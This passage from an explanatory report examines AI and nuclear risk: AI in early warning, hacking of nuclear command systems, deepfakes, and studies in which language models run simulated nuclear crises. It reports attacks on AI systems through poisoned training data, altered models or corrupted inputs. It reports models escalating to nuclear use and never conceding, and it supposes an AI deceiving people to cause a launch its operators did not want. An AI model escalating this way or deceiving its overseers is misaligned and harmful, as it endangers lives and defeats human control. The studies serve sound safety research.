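Software that predicts when a part will wear out meets nearly all of these conditions. A system that combines all the sensor data into a single verdict on whether an attack is under way meets very few. The stakes are extremely high, people would have only minutes to review the verdict, and they might not learn whether it was right until warheads landed or failed to land. A tool that alerts officers to a possibly broken sensor falls in between. They could compare its advice with the other sensors, and they could still do their jobs if it stopped working.

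The risk also depends on whether the AI can raise an alarm or only cast doubt on one. If officers used it only to check warnings from existing sensors for errors, it could not start a false alarm by itself. But it might wrongly label a real attack a false alarm, and a military that fears a surprise attack may consider that the worse mistake.

Depp and Scharre raise the idea of a "dual algorithm" rule to keep errors independent. It would require two AI systems with different designs and training data to agree, which would also make it harder for an intruder to deceive both. The idea is promising, but both systems would be trained on simulated nuclear attacks, and if the people who wrote the simulations had the same mistaken expectations, both might fail in the same situation. The existing check against a second kind of sensor would be more dependable, as long as officers saw that sensor's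 data separately.

People's trust in the software may change over time. Horowitz describes a period of hype, when users think a new technology works better than it does and stop looking for errors. Later the technology may improve faster than its reputation, so that people trust it too little. He concludes that the optimists and the pessimists could both be right at different times. On this view the early years are the most dangerous, and a military would benefit from gaining experience with low-risk uses first. But Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests that complacency may return once a system has become very reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite research that the best remedy for misplaced trust is a design that makes people verify the output themselves, and that simplistic or overly demanding explanations can make the problem worse.

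The danger from a malfunctioning AI may depend as much on a country's nuclear forces as on its software. Lin notes that a country without vulnerable silo-based missiles would face less risk from a false alarm. Horowitz expects states to take fewer chances with AI if they are confident that enough of their weapons would survive a first strike to retaliate. The states most tempted to rely on fast, automated warning would therefore be those that fear losing their weapons in a surprise attack. Their leaders would have the least time to find out that a warning was false.

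## Could hackers turn a national security AI towards nuclear war?

Hackers might be able to help start a nuclear war, but they would find it much easier to mislead or frighten a country's leaders than to launch a weapon themselves. Corrupting an AI system that sorts warnings or intelligence could give them another way to mislead those leaders. There is no publicly known case of an AI, or a hacker using one, breaking into a nuclear command system. A government would have strong reasons to keep such a break-in secret, so the public evidence consists of official reviews, tests of military computers and studies by outside specialists.

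### What official reviews found

The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), which predates modern AI, warned that the United States "cannot be confident" its critical computer systems would work under attack from a sophisticated opponent. The 24 Pentagon advisers behind it spent 18 months on the subject and heard more than 50 briefings. Some of their evidence came from exercises in which small teams of the military's own testers attacked military networks with tools anyone could download. The attacks were typically so disruptive that the organisers had to restart the exercise without them.

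Those exercises covered military operations in general. For nuclear forces, the board mainly reported a gap in knowledge. The Pentagon regularly checked that the forces were reliable and ready, but nobody had tested most of the systems from end to end against the most capable attackers. The board still expected the nuclear deterrent to remain viable because only a few states could mount such an attack, and they had a lot to lose if the United States traced it to them.

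GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) examined test reports from 2012 to 2017 on selected weapons under development. Testers routinely found flaws that could stop a weapon from doing its job. They took control of systems with fairly simple tools and mostly went unnoticed. Lin (2021), in *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons*, reports that the Pentagon testers got into one system within an hour and controlled it fully within a day, and that in another case they made a message appear on the operators' screens asking for two quarters to continue. The officials in charge of the weapons programmes nevertheless told GAO that their systems were secure, and dismissed some of the results as unrealistic.

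GAO did not name the weapons and kept the details for a classified briefing to Congress, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the flaws were in nuclear systems. GAO also cautioned that engineers might fix some flaws before the weapons entered service. NTI's *Cyber-Nuclear Fact Sheet* cites GAO's findings to argue that "nuclear weapons can be hacked", a stronger claim than they support.

The warheads may be fairly safe from hackers because they are old. HSToday's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* describes another GAO report, in which officials from the agency that maintains American warheads said that current ones generally contain little information technology that is at risk. Newer weapons, due to enter service after 2030, may contain more. The officials were not talking about the computers that warn of an attack or carry orders.

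The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Cybersecurity* (2026), announced in January, addresses those computers more directly. It aims to assess how effectively the Pentagon has reduced cyber risks in its high-risk NC3 systems. Meanwhile, GAO (2026) found that staff cuts since May 2025 had limited the depth and breadth of the Pentagon testing office's oversight of all kinds of weapons.

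### What independent studies concluded

In 2016, NTI convened former officials, military leaders and technical experts to study cyber threats to American nuclear weapons. The resulting report, *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age* (Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer, 2018), concluded that technical defences alone could not provide enough confidence in nuclear weapons systems. It advised the government to assume that intruders might already have compromised some of them. Earlier in 2018, the Pentagon had called its nuclear command system "assured and effective". Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer replied that such a statement could at best be true at the moment it was made.

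Unal and Lewis (2018), in the Chatham House paper *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, judged the likelihood of attempted cyberattacks on nuclear weapons systems to be "relatively high and increasing", but acknowledged that probabilities in this field are hard to quantify. They relied largely on published sources and found very little public information about any nuclear power except the United States. Succeeding in such an attack would be much harder than attempting one. In a separate article, *Cyber Armageddon*, Unal (2018) wrote that an attack on these systems would require extraordinary capabilities of the kind states have.

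The agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because they are not fully independent. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer relied heavily on the Defense Science Board's report, and Lin belonged to their study group. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer also had no confirmed attack to examine, and wrote in September 2018 that nobody had publicly disclosed a cyberattack on a nuclear weapons system. The closest case is in Unal and Lewis's paper, which cites reports that the United States had infiltrated parts of North Korea's missile systems and caused some tests to fail. If the reports are true, they show that a capable state can make another country's missiles fail, but not that it can make them launch.

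### Launching a weapon directly

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer considered an unauthorised launch order sent through a compromised command system "less credible" than their other scenarios, but thought the risk might grow. They worried more that a cyberattack could help thieves get past the physical security around a weapon.

A direct launch is hardest. Unlike someone deceiving a president, the intruder would have to get past every safeguard against a launch, including locks, codes, separate networks and crews who check each order, and remain unnoticed until the missile had left.

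### Making leaders believe an attack is under way

In the first of NTI's four scenarios, screens at NORAD show many incoming missiles during a crisis with Russia. The president knows that someone may have faked the warning but has only minutes to decide, and could lose much of the American nuclear force by waiting. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer say this could "absolutely" happen.

The main evidence cited is that warning systems have accidentally reported missiles that did not exist, in 1980 and 1983. Officers recognized both alarms as false, so these cases don't prove that a hacker could produce a false report good enough to survive checking. But a deliberate deception could be harder to detect than the random numbers of missiles reported in 1980, because a hacker could make the false attack look plausible.

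Other researchers also see corrupted information as the greatest danger. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, compares how cyber operations might lead to deliberate escalation, inadvertent escalation or accidental nuclear use. It finds that attacks that exploit people's trust in data pose the greatest risk of escalation. Unal and Lewis likewise write that inadvertent launches could result from "unwitting reliance on false information".

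Leaders who know about the risk of hacking could be more cautious because they have another reason to doubt a warning, but they could also doubt a real one. A state planning a nuclear attack might prefer that they did, and Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer think a state would be more likely to hide its own attack from the other side's warning system than to fake one.

### Cutting communications

An attack on communications could lead to war even without a false warning. Leaders who couldn't reach their own forces might fear that they were about to lose the ability to retaliate. If they couldn't reach the other government either, they couldn't ask what was happening.

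In 2010, a technical fault cut contact with 50 nuclear missiles in Wyoming for about 45 minutes. It happened in peacetime and did not lead to a crisis. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer point out that a cyberattack could have had the same effect. During a war, officers might well have taken the loss of contact for the start of an attack.

Leaders could also lose confidence in the weapons. If they discovered in a crisis that someone had tampered with some of them, they would have to guess how many others were affected and whether an attack would follow. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer note that even a false but credible claim of tampering could have this effect. In the most extreme scenario, which they consider the least likely, leaders might feel they had to use their weapons before they lost them.

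### When spying looks like an attack

A state might break into a rival's nuclear command system only to learn what the rival is planning. In one of Lin's scenarios, the United States detects a Russian or Chinese intrusion in its NC3 during a crisis. The intruders want to check that the Americans are not preparing to use nuclear weapons, but the Americans fear that the intruders are trying to disable their nuclear forces. The United States might respond by raising its alert level, and the intruders would then see the preparations they had been worried about.

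Spying and sabotage are hard to tell apart because someone who can read a system's information may also be able to damage it. Unal and Lewis write that a state may not discover an intrusion for days or years, if it ever does. Spies could therefore break in during a quiet period, and the victim might find the evidence during a later crisis and assume the intrusion was recent.

In Lin's other scenario, the attack is real but has a limited aim. Some American systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces. Early in a conventional war, Russia or China might attack these systems to weaken the conventional forces, but the United States would interpret this as an attack on its nuclear command. Such an attack wouldn't require unusual recklessness, because militaries have often attacked an enemy's communications at that stage of a war.

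Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer think an agreement between governments not to attack each other's nuclear command systems would be difficult to reach and essentially impossible to verify. They suggest that countries could instead separate their nuclear systems from their conventional ones, which would make an attacker's intentions clearer. But shared systems are cheaper, and some governments may want to keep them because an enemy might hesitate to attack anything with a nuclear role. Lin proposes a more modest step, which would require American officials to consider in writing, before approving a war plan, whether an adversary could mistake a conventional operation for an attack on its nuclear forces.

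### How an intruder could exploit AI

AI gives intruders new things to alter. The Federation of American Scientists memo on assessing AI for nuclear command lists three broad kinds: the data a model learns from, the model itself, and the information it receives in use. Altering any of these could distort the analysis of a warning. The memo adds that nobody may notice, because large models are so hard to understand.

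The usual reliability tests are also a poor measure of how well an AI system would withstand a deliberate attack. Even if the software handled thousands of simulated warnings without a mistake, an intruder would look for a situation in which it fails and then try to create it. An enemy could therefore choose when to trigger a failure that would happen by chance only once in a million years.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February 2026 meeting of more than 60 people from government, industry and research. It lists, as one policy option, a special testing programme for nuclear AI that would examine how the systems fail under deliberate attack. It also warns of "function creep", in which people gradually start using a tool for more sensitive decisions than it was meant for. Even a thorough security test might then no longer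 be relevant, because the testers would have examined the tool for a less dangerous job.

Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, interviewed 32 experts for NTI, partly out of concern that a human in the loop may be "necessary but insufficient". They warn that AI could help an adversary identify, deceive or pressure the people who look after nuclear weapons. Not every expert they interviewed would agree with each point.

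The best protection is probably still checking the sensor data separately, as in 1979 and 1980. This works against a hacker as well as a malfunction, unless the hacker has corrupted both sources.

### Deepfakes and false signals

Someone may be able to mislead a president without hacking a military computer. *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Dumbacher, 2025), an essay in Foreign Affairs, argues that fabricated video, images or audio could contribute to a nuclear launch. Shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a deepfake showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to put down their weapons. In 2023, another deepfake led people to believe that Vladimir Putin had declared a full-scale mobilisation.

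If American sensors detected a possible attack, Dumbacher writes, officials would look for confirmation in both secret and public information, including foreign leaders' recent statements, news reports and social media. A convincing fake video could therefore lead a president to mistake a harmless event, such as a Russian missile test, for the start of a war. The president might see the video on a phone before any intelligence officer had examined it, and Dumbacher suggests that leaders may trust their own eyes and devices more than an official assessment.

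A deepfake alone would be unlikely to convince the United States that missiles were on their way, because satellites and radars would detect none. It could do more damage combined with a false alarm or a real but harmless launch. According to Blair, NORAD at one time gave intelligence about an enemy's intentions the same weight as a satellite or radar report, so a fake that influenced this intelligence could have helped to confirm a false warning. A fake might also worsen a crisis over several days, while leaders decided whether to mobilise troops or raise their forces' alert level and no sensor could settle the question.

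The examples so far support a limited version of this concern. Dumbacher does not claim that either deepfake changed a military decision. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) describes an article by Polina Sinovets on a more serious case. In October 2022, Russia ran a disinformation campaign about a "dirty bomb", a device that uses ordinary explosives to spread radioactive material. Sinovets argues that the campaign, which included deepfakes, risked a war between Russia and NATO. Even if that is right, the Russian government had many other ways to spread the falsehood, so it is hard to know how much the deepfakes added.

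Dumbacher proposes that intelligence agencies track which information comes from AI and tell policymakers when they use it. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, already labels the AI-generated content in its reports. Dumbacher would also allow only verified, unaltered data in critical conference calls, and suggests Congress might require presidents to consult congressional leaders before a nuclear first strike, or give intelligence staff a set period to check the information behind a decision.

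The consultation rule would not help much against a false warning, because a deceived president would believe the enemy had already attacked and would see the launch as retaliation. Having time to check the information would help more. But in a real attack, the United States could lose its silo-based missiles by waiting. Dumbacher accepts this and argues that accuracy should come before speed, because other American weapons would survive to retaliate.

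### A third party that wants a war

Someone else could also trick two nuclear powers into fighting, which specialists call a "catalytic" nuclear war. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer think a third party or non-state group would be the most plausible source of a fake warning. Russia, for example, would have little reason to convince the United States that Russian missiles were coming, because the United States would probably respond by attacking Russia. A terrorist group or another hostile government might not care if that happened.

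A false news story has already provoked a public nuclear threat from a senior minister, without any hacking or deepfake. The Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* recounts that in 2016 a website reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that his country was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry then said the story was fictitious, and the exchange did not lead to a conflict.

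The groups that would most want to start a nuclear war are probably the least able to break into a warning system, if Unal is right that this takes the abilities of a state. They could produce fabricated media far more easily. A government with better hackers would have more to fear from being caught and from the effects of a nuclear war on its own people, but it might hope the victim would blame someone else. Lin calls such an attack a "false flag" operation. It would weaken one of the Defense Science Board's reasons for confidence, that the United States could identify who had carried out a very serious attack.

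### AI as attacker and defender

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their own software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June 2026 review by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but a less clear practical gain in finding them.

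This progress could weaken the Defense Science Board's other reason for confidence, that only a few states could carry out the most advanced attacks. If AI gave smaller groups similar skills, fear of retaliation would protect nuclear systems less well. That may not have happened. The board defines the most capable attackers as those who can spend billions of dollars and many years creating weaknesses in well-protected systems, and a model that is good at exploiting existing flaws does not replace all of that.

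Defenders can use the same tools to examine their own systems before an attacker reaches them. The Federation of American Scientists' account of the February meeting lists searching for software flaws among the lower-risk uses of nuclear AI, and Dumbacher, who would keep AI out of early warning, would allow it for cybersecurity. But Unal and Lewis point out that an attacker needs only one way in, while defenders have to protect every critical part at once. Defenders also have to fix the flaws they find, and a military can't change a nuclear system as quickly as a company can update an app.

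Using AI to find more of the intrusions in its networks could make a country more secure in the long run, but its leaders might discover an old spying operation during a crisis.

Lin recommends several precautions that do not depend on keeping every intruder out. Operators would work as if an adversary had already compromised their systems, and people would be able to run the most important functions by hand. The military would run its old and new command systems side by side until the new one had proved reliable, which could take years and would require more staff and money. The United States could also give up launch on warning. Lin acknowledges that this would make the threat of retaliation somewhat less credible, but it would give technicians time to find out whether a warning was real.

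## What do language models advise in simulated nuclear crises?

An AI system could give a leader dangerous advice even if nobody has hacked it and it works as its makers intended. Researchers have tested for this by having large language models run imaginary countries in a nuclear crisis, or by asking them what a real government should do. The models often chose nuclear threats, and in some games they used nuclear weapons most of the time. But the results depend heavily on the rules of the game, and the same model can look restrained in one experiment and reckless in another.

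### The first experiments

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which copies of one language model ran eight invented countries. Over 14 simulated days, each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and another model described the consequences. Some simulations began with an invasion or a cyberattack, others peacefully.

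Researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in simulations. All five escalated in some way, often suddenly and unpredictably, and most did so even when the simulation began peacefully. The simulated countries tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, according to a summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

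Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with people in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, a post on the blog skyresearch, the human participants were 214 national security experts. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts', and they changed when the researchers altered the scenario. The study is one of the few direct comparisons with people, but the game had no nuclear options, so it can't show whether models are more likely than experts to use nuclear weapons.

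### Payne's 21 games

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in a longer crisis between two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 played 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once. Payne reports 14 games per model because he counts the game against itself twice, once for each side.

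On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 possible actions, ranging from complete surrender through diplomatic pressure and conventional war to an all-out nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. A side won outright if it gained enough territory. Otherwise, the side that was ahead at the end won.

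The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level at least once.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Claude's 86 per cent is the share of its games in which it reached the tactical level (12 of 14), not the share of its moves. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, notes that no model took actions at or above that level in more than 11 per cent of its moves. The first column may also overstate actual nuclear use, because Payne counted every action ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike, and two of the higher-ranked actions are only threats to attack cities.

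The figure most people heard, 95 per cent, is a share of games, not of individual models. In his results, Payne gives it as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. Later in the paper, he gives the same figure for games with at least some tactical nuclear use. Both could be right, since each would mean 20 of the 21 games. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), used the first meaning in its headline, while Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) used the second.

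No model ever made a concession, although eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action any model chose was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7 per cent of all moves. Models that were losing sometimes became less violent, but they still made no concessions. A leader who asked such a model how to end a crisis might never hear about compromise.

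### Deadlines and accidents

GPT-5.2 reached the tactical nuclear level in only one of its six open-ended games, but in all eight of its games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. Against the other models, it lost every open-ended game and won 75 per cent of those with a deadline. In one contest over mineral deposits, it was losing on the last turn. It called nuclear use extremely dangerous but wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then ordered a limited nuclear strike and won.

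Payne reasonably warns that a model which seems safe in one kind of test may be dangerous in another, but the deadlines may not fully explain why the models behaved differently. The open-ended games were about alliances and shifts in power, while the games with deadlines included one in which defeat meant the destruction of the government and another in which the enemy was supposedly about to launch a nuclear attack. Payne acknowledges that he could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories.

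The table shows all-out nuclear war in 14 per cent of GPT-5.2's games, but the model never chose it. Payne's game included random accidents, which stood for technical failures, miscommunication or unauthorised acts. Each time a model chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe. GPT-5.2 chose a series of tactical strikes in one game and a final warning in another, and accidents turned both into all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

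The LessWrong critique objects that these accidents happened 46 times in 21 games and could only make an action more severe. Payne had a good reason to include them, because accidents can make a real crisis worse, but they should not count as a model's own decisions. The critique also attributes the difference between Claude and GPT-5.2 partly to luck. This is plausible, because Claude often threatened to attack cities, which was only two steps below all-out war. Even without accidents, 14 games are too few to show that Claude would never go further. If it chose all-out war in one game in ten on average, there would still be a nearly one-in-four chance that it would not do so in any of 14 games.

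One of Payne's scenarios resembles the false warnings that could cause an inadvertent nuclear war. In the prompt, each side reads that its opponent is preparing a massive nuclear strike, and that failing to act first "means certain destruction". Against GPT-5.2, Gemini chose all-out war on the fourth turn. Against Gemini, Claude began by returning its forces to their original positions, because acting on "potentially flawed intelligence" might cause the war it was trying to prevent. Claude later escalated and won. These are single games, so they reveal little about either model in general, but they show that a language model can question a warning even when its instructions favor acting on it.

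### 380,000 answers

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used much shorter questions and collected far more answers. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, and the company Scale AI. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about crises and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which real country had to decide and by adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

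For each crisis, a model had to recommend one of five courses: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The models recommended one of the two nuclear courses in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers. ERNIE had the lowest rate and GLM the highest, and both come from Chinese developers. Nearly all of these answers recommended only a threat. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

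The models' answers often changed when the same prompt was repeated. A model gave the same advice in all five runs on only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts, with a range from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. On 24 per cent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear course in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers who asked the same question a minute apart might therefore get opposite advice on whether to make a nuclear threat.

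This inconsistency also makes averages harder to interpret. A model that recommends a nuclear threat in 20 per cent of its answers might always do so in one crisis out of five, or it might do so at random, one time in five, in every crisis. Officers could learn from study when to expect such advice from the first model, but not from the second. DeepSeek was closer to the second kind, since 78 per cent of its nuclear answers came from prompts on which its recommendations varied between runs. A consistent model isn't necessarily cautious, though. Gemini was the most consistent in crises, and it also recommended nuclear use most often.

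On average, the models recommended a nuclear course of action in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and good advice might reflect them. In a smaller sample, for example, a quarter of the answers about China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. But a model that predicts nuclear threats from North Korea might also lead an American analyst to expect them.

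A model's advice in a crisis also poorly predicted its advice on other nuclear questions. Claude was among the least forceful models in crises, but it rejected cooperation on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

### The same game in Japanese

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested whether the language of a prompt changes a model's decision. Nine models advised a fictional country called Alpha on the last of ten rounds in a contest over resources. Alpha had nuclear weapons ready to fire, and its rival, Beta, had none and could not retaliate. Touchent ran each version of the game 30 times in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese.

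Under the game's rules, launching destroyed Beta and guaranteed victory with no risk. According to the prompt, the model's leaders expected it to win. The prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent wanted to see whether a model would choose not to launch when nothing in the game rewarded restraint.

When Alpha was far ahead and would win anyway, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. When the two countries were level, it launched in 93 per cent of English runs and 17 per cent of Japanese ones. When Alpha could not win without a launch, the language made little difference, and Claude Sonnet launched in 97 per cent of English runs and 90 per cent of Japanese ones.

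The language the model reasoned in seemed to matter more than the language of the question. In a separate test of the version where Alpha was far ahead, Touchent told Claude Sonnet to reason entirely in one language. With an English prompt, it launched in 93 per cent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese. Telling the model to reason in English more than doubled its original launch rate of 40 per cent.

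In Japanese, the model more often brought up moral costs or the loss of millions of lives, although the prompt mentioned neither. Moral language also accompanied restraint in the original English runs, where Claude Sonnet launched in one of the 13 runs with such language and 11 of the 17 without it. Touchent suggests that Japanese texts about the atomic bombings may have influenced the model, but he could not examine its training data. He also cautions that the moral language may not have caused the restraint, because the model produced its reasoning and its decision together.

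GPT-5.2 and three other models launched in at least 83 per cent of runs in every version of the game and every language. Gemini Pro 3.1 launched less often in Japanese, but only when Alpha was far ahead. A safety test in one language may therefore give the wrong impression of how a model behaves in another, which matters to any military that doesn't work in English.

### Why did the models escalate?

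GPT-5.2 was tested in all three of the 2026 studies, and its willingness to use nuclear weapons varied so much with the set-up that no single number can describe it. It recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues' crisis questions. In Payne's study, it reached the tactical nuclear level in one of six open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. In Touchent's game, it launched in at least 93 per cent of runs.

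League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the goals given to AI players explain much of the escalation in simulated crises. The two Lawrence Livermore analysts expected their AI players to escalate, as those in earlier studies had. They set up a border dispute between two nuclear powers and let the players choose their own aims and describe their moves freely. The players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

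League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say they can't tell which difference from Payne's game mattered. But their explanation fits the other results fairly well. Touchent told the models to win and saw many launches, while Jensen and colleagues set no such goal and saw very few recommendations to use nuclear weapons.

Payne's rules rewarded escalation too. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and threats to destroy cities counted at full value only after someone had used a nuclear weapon. Nuclear use weakened both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not affect who won. Payne hid the numerical ranking of the actions from the models, but they could see territory change hands and may have learned from this that restraint was making them lose.

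The choice of model must also matter, because models behaved differently under identical rules. When Alpha was far ahead in Touchent's English game, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched and GPT-5.2 always did. Payne suspects that part of the difference comes from training in which people reward answers they consider helpful and harmless. He thinks this training may make GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, but that a looming defeat can overcome its reluctance.

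Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the texts models learn from. The classic works on nuclear strategy deal mainly with threats and resolve, and far fewer works explain how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, so that their enemies will believe them. Officials can be more doubtful in private, but models aren't trained on those conversations.

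League and Dawson propose an experiment that could help settle the matter. Researchers would use one model and one scenario, varying only whether the players receive a goal and whether they choose moves from a list or describe their own. This would need only a few hundred runs. It would not directly test Panda and Reddie's explanation, which would require training similar models on different texts.

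### How far the results apply to real crises

Games with invented countries and simple rules leave out most of what a government would consider. An article from RUSI, a British defence research institute, *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, says that abstract games like Payne's offer limited insight into how a real conflict would escalate. Its author uses more concrete scenarios, including a war between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030. But more realism may bring a different problem. In League and Dawson's simulations of the Napoleonic wars, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened, apparently because the model was repeating history instead of responding to the game.

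A fixed list of answers can also force a model to recommend something it otherwise wouldn't. Jensen and colleagues tested this by adding "none of the above" to a sample of their questions. The models chose it in 12 of 64 crisis answers. Across all subjects, most of the alternatives they proposed were close to one of the original options, and those that differed were not all more restrained. The fixed list therefore probably didn't cause most of the nuclear threats, though it left out useful steps such as consulting allies or asking for more information.

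Models may act differently in a simulation because no one can die in it. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike. His launch rates therefore don't reflect these refusals, which might be a safeguard in some real conversations. Rivera and colleagues told their models that their actions would have real consequences, and the models still escalated. But those models were much older, so we can't tell from these two studies how much the label "game" matters.

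People may also be more aggressive in games than in life. League and Dawson note that wargames give human players a strong bias towards action. To show that AI models are unusually willing to use nuclear weapons, researchers would need people to play the same games, and neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had human players. Jensen and colleagues explain that experts disagree so much that a fair comparison would need a wide range of them. The comparison would still be worth the effort, because without it researchers can't tell whether a nuclear threat in 20 per cent of answers is more or less than human advisers would recommend.

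Payne expected newer versions to replace the models he tested soon, and they have. His percentages describe three older models, and their successors may be safer or more dangerous. Newer models will probably still need to be tested for inconsistency and for the effects of deadlines, goals and language.

### From bad advice to a launch

These experiments are good evidence that language models can give unreliable advice about nuclear crises. Asking the same question again can change the recommendation, and so can an ordinary change to the question, such as its language or the country concerned. A leader might not notice this, because the model gives fluent reasons for every answer. People's tendency to rely too much on such advice would make the problem worse.

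A military using a model for this kind of analysis could reduce the danger by asking each question many times and showing officers the whole range of answers. It would also have to test the exact system it planned to use. Jensen and colleagues point out that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the basic versions they studied.

The LessWrong critique suggests it would be safer to let an AI object to escalation but never propose it. Claude's doubts about the reported attack in Payne's game show why this might be useful. But Gemini chose all-out war after the same kind of report, so officers would first need evidence that a particular model reliably raises such doubts.

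The experiments can't show how likely a real launch is. In Payne's games, the models were the leaders, and nobody could overrule them. Payne writes that no one proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. In a real crisis, a model's recommendation would have to reach a leader through advisers who might reject it, and the leader would have to agree. None of the studies measured how often that would happen, so Claude's 86 per cent is not the chance that an AI adviser would cause a nuclear strike.

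## Could an AI launch nuclear weapons itself?

There is no public evidence that any country has given an AI the power to launch nuclear weapons, and most leaders have strong reasons to keep that power themselves. The nearest precedent is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built to order retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. An AI could also try to cause a launch its operators did not want. Locks, codes and crews would make a direct launch very difficult, so it would probably have to deceive or persuade people.

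### The Soviet "Dead Hand"

In the 1970s, Soviet planners feared that a sudden American strike could kill their leaders before anyone ordered a response. Many missiles might survive, but their crews would have no order to fire. The planners' solution was a system called Perimeter, nicknamed the "Dead Hand". It entered service in 1985, according to the journalist David Hoffman's 2012 article in West Hawaii Today about Valery Yarynich, the Soviet colonel who perfected it.

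Perimeter used rockets that would fly over the Soviet missile fields and broadcast the launch order by radio. The missiles would then launch without any action by their crews. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes a rehearsal on 13 November 1984. The Soviet general staff activated the system from a simulated war room in Leningrad. A radio station near Moscow sent the launch order to a communications rocket, which relayed it to a long-range missile in Kazakhstan. American intelligence tracked both launches, but they looked like an ordinary test.

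In all the accounts, Soviet leaders or commanders had to activate Perimeter first, but the accounts differ on how much people controlled after that. According to the journalist Nicholas Thompson, in a radio interview published by KPBS (2009), the activated system checked for evidence of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and then tried to contact the defence ministry. It shut down if it got through; otherwise, a junior official in a bunker received the power to launch. An account on the political website Daily Kos (2009) puts three or four duty officers in the bunker, with a checklist to confirm that the system was on, that they had lost all contact with their commanders, and that there were signs of nuclear strikes.

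Blair describes a smaller human role, in which the system needed only a small team to carry out some mechanical steps after activation and everything else was automatic. Vitalii Kataev, a former adviser on the defence industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee, apparently described even less human involvement. The blog post *Dead Hand Revealed* (2010), which summarises an interview with him, says that sensors alone could launch the communications rockets once leaders had lifted a block.

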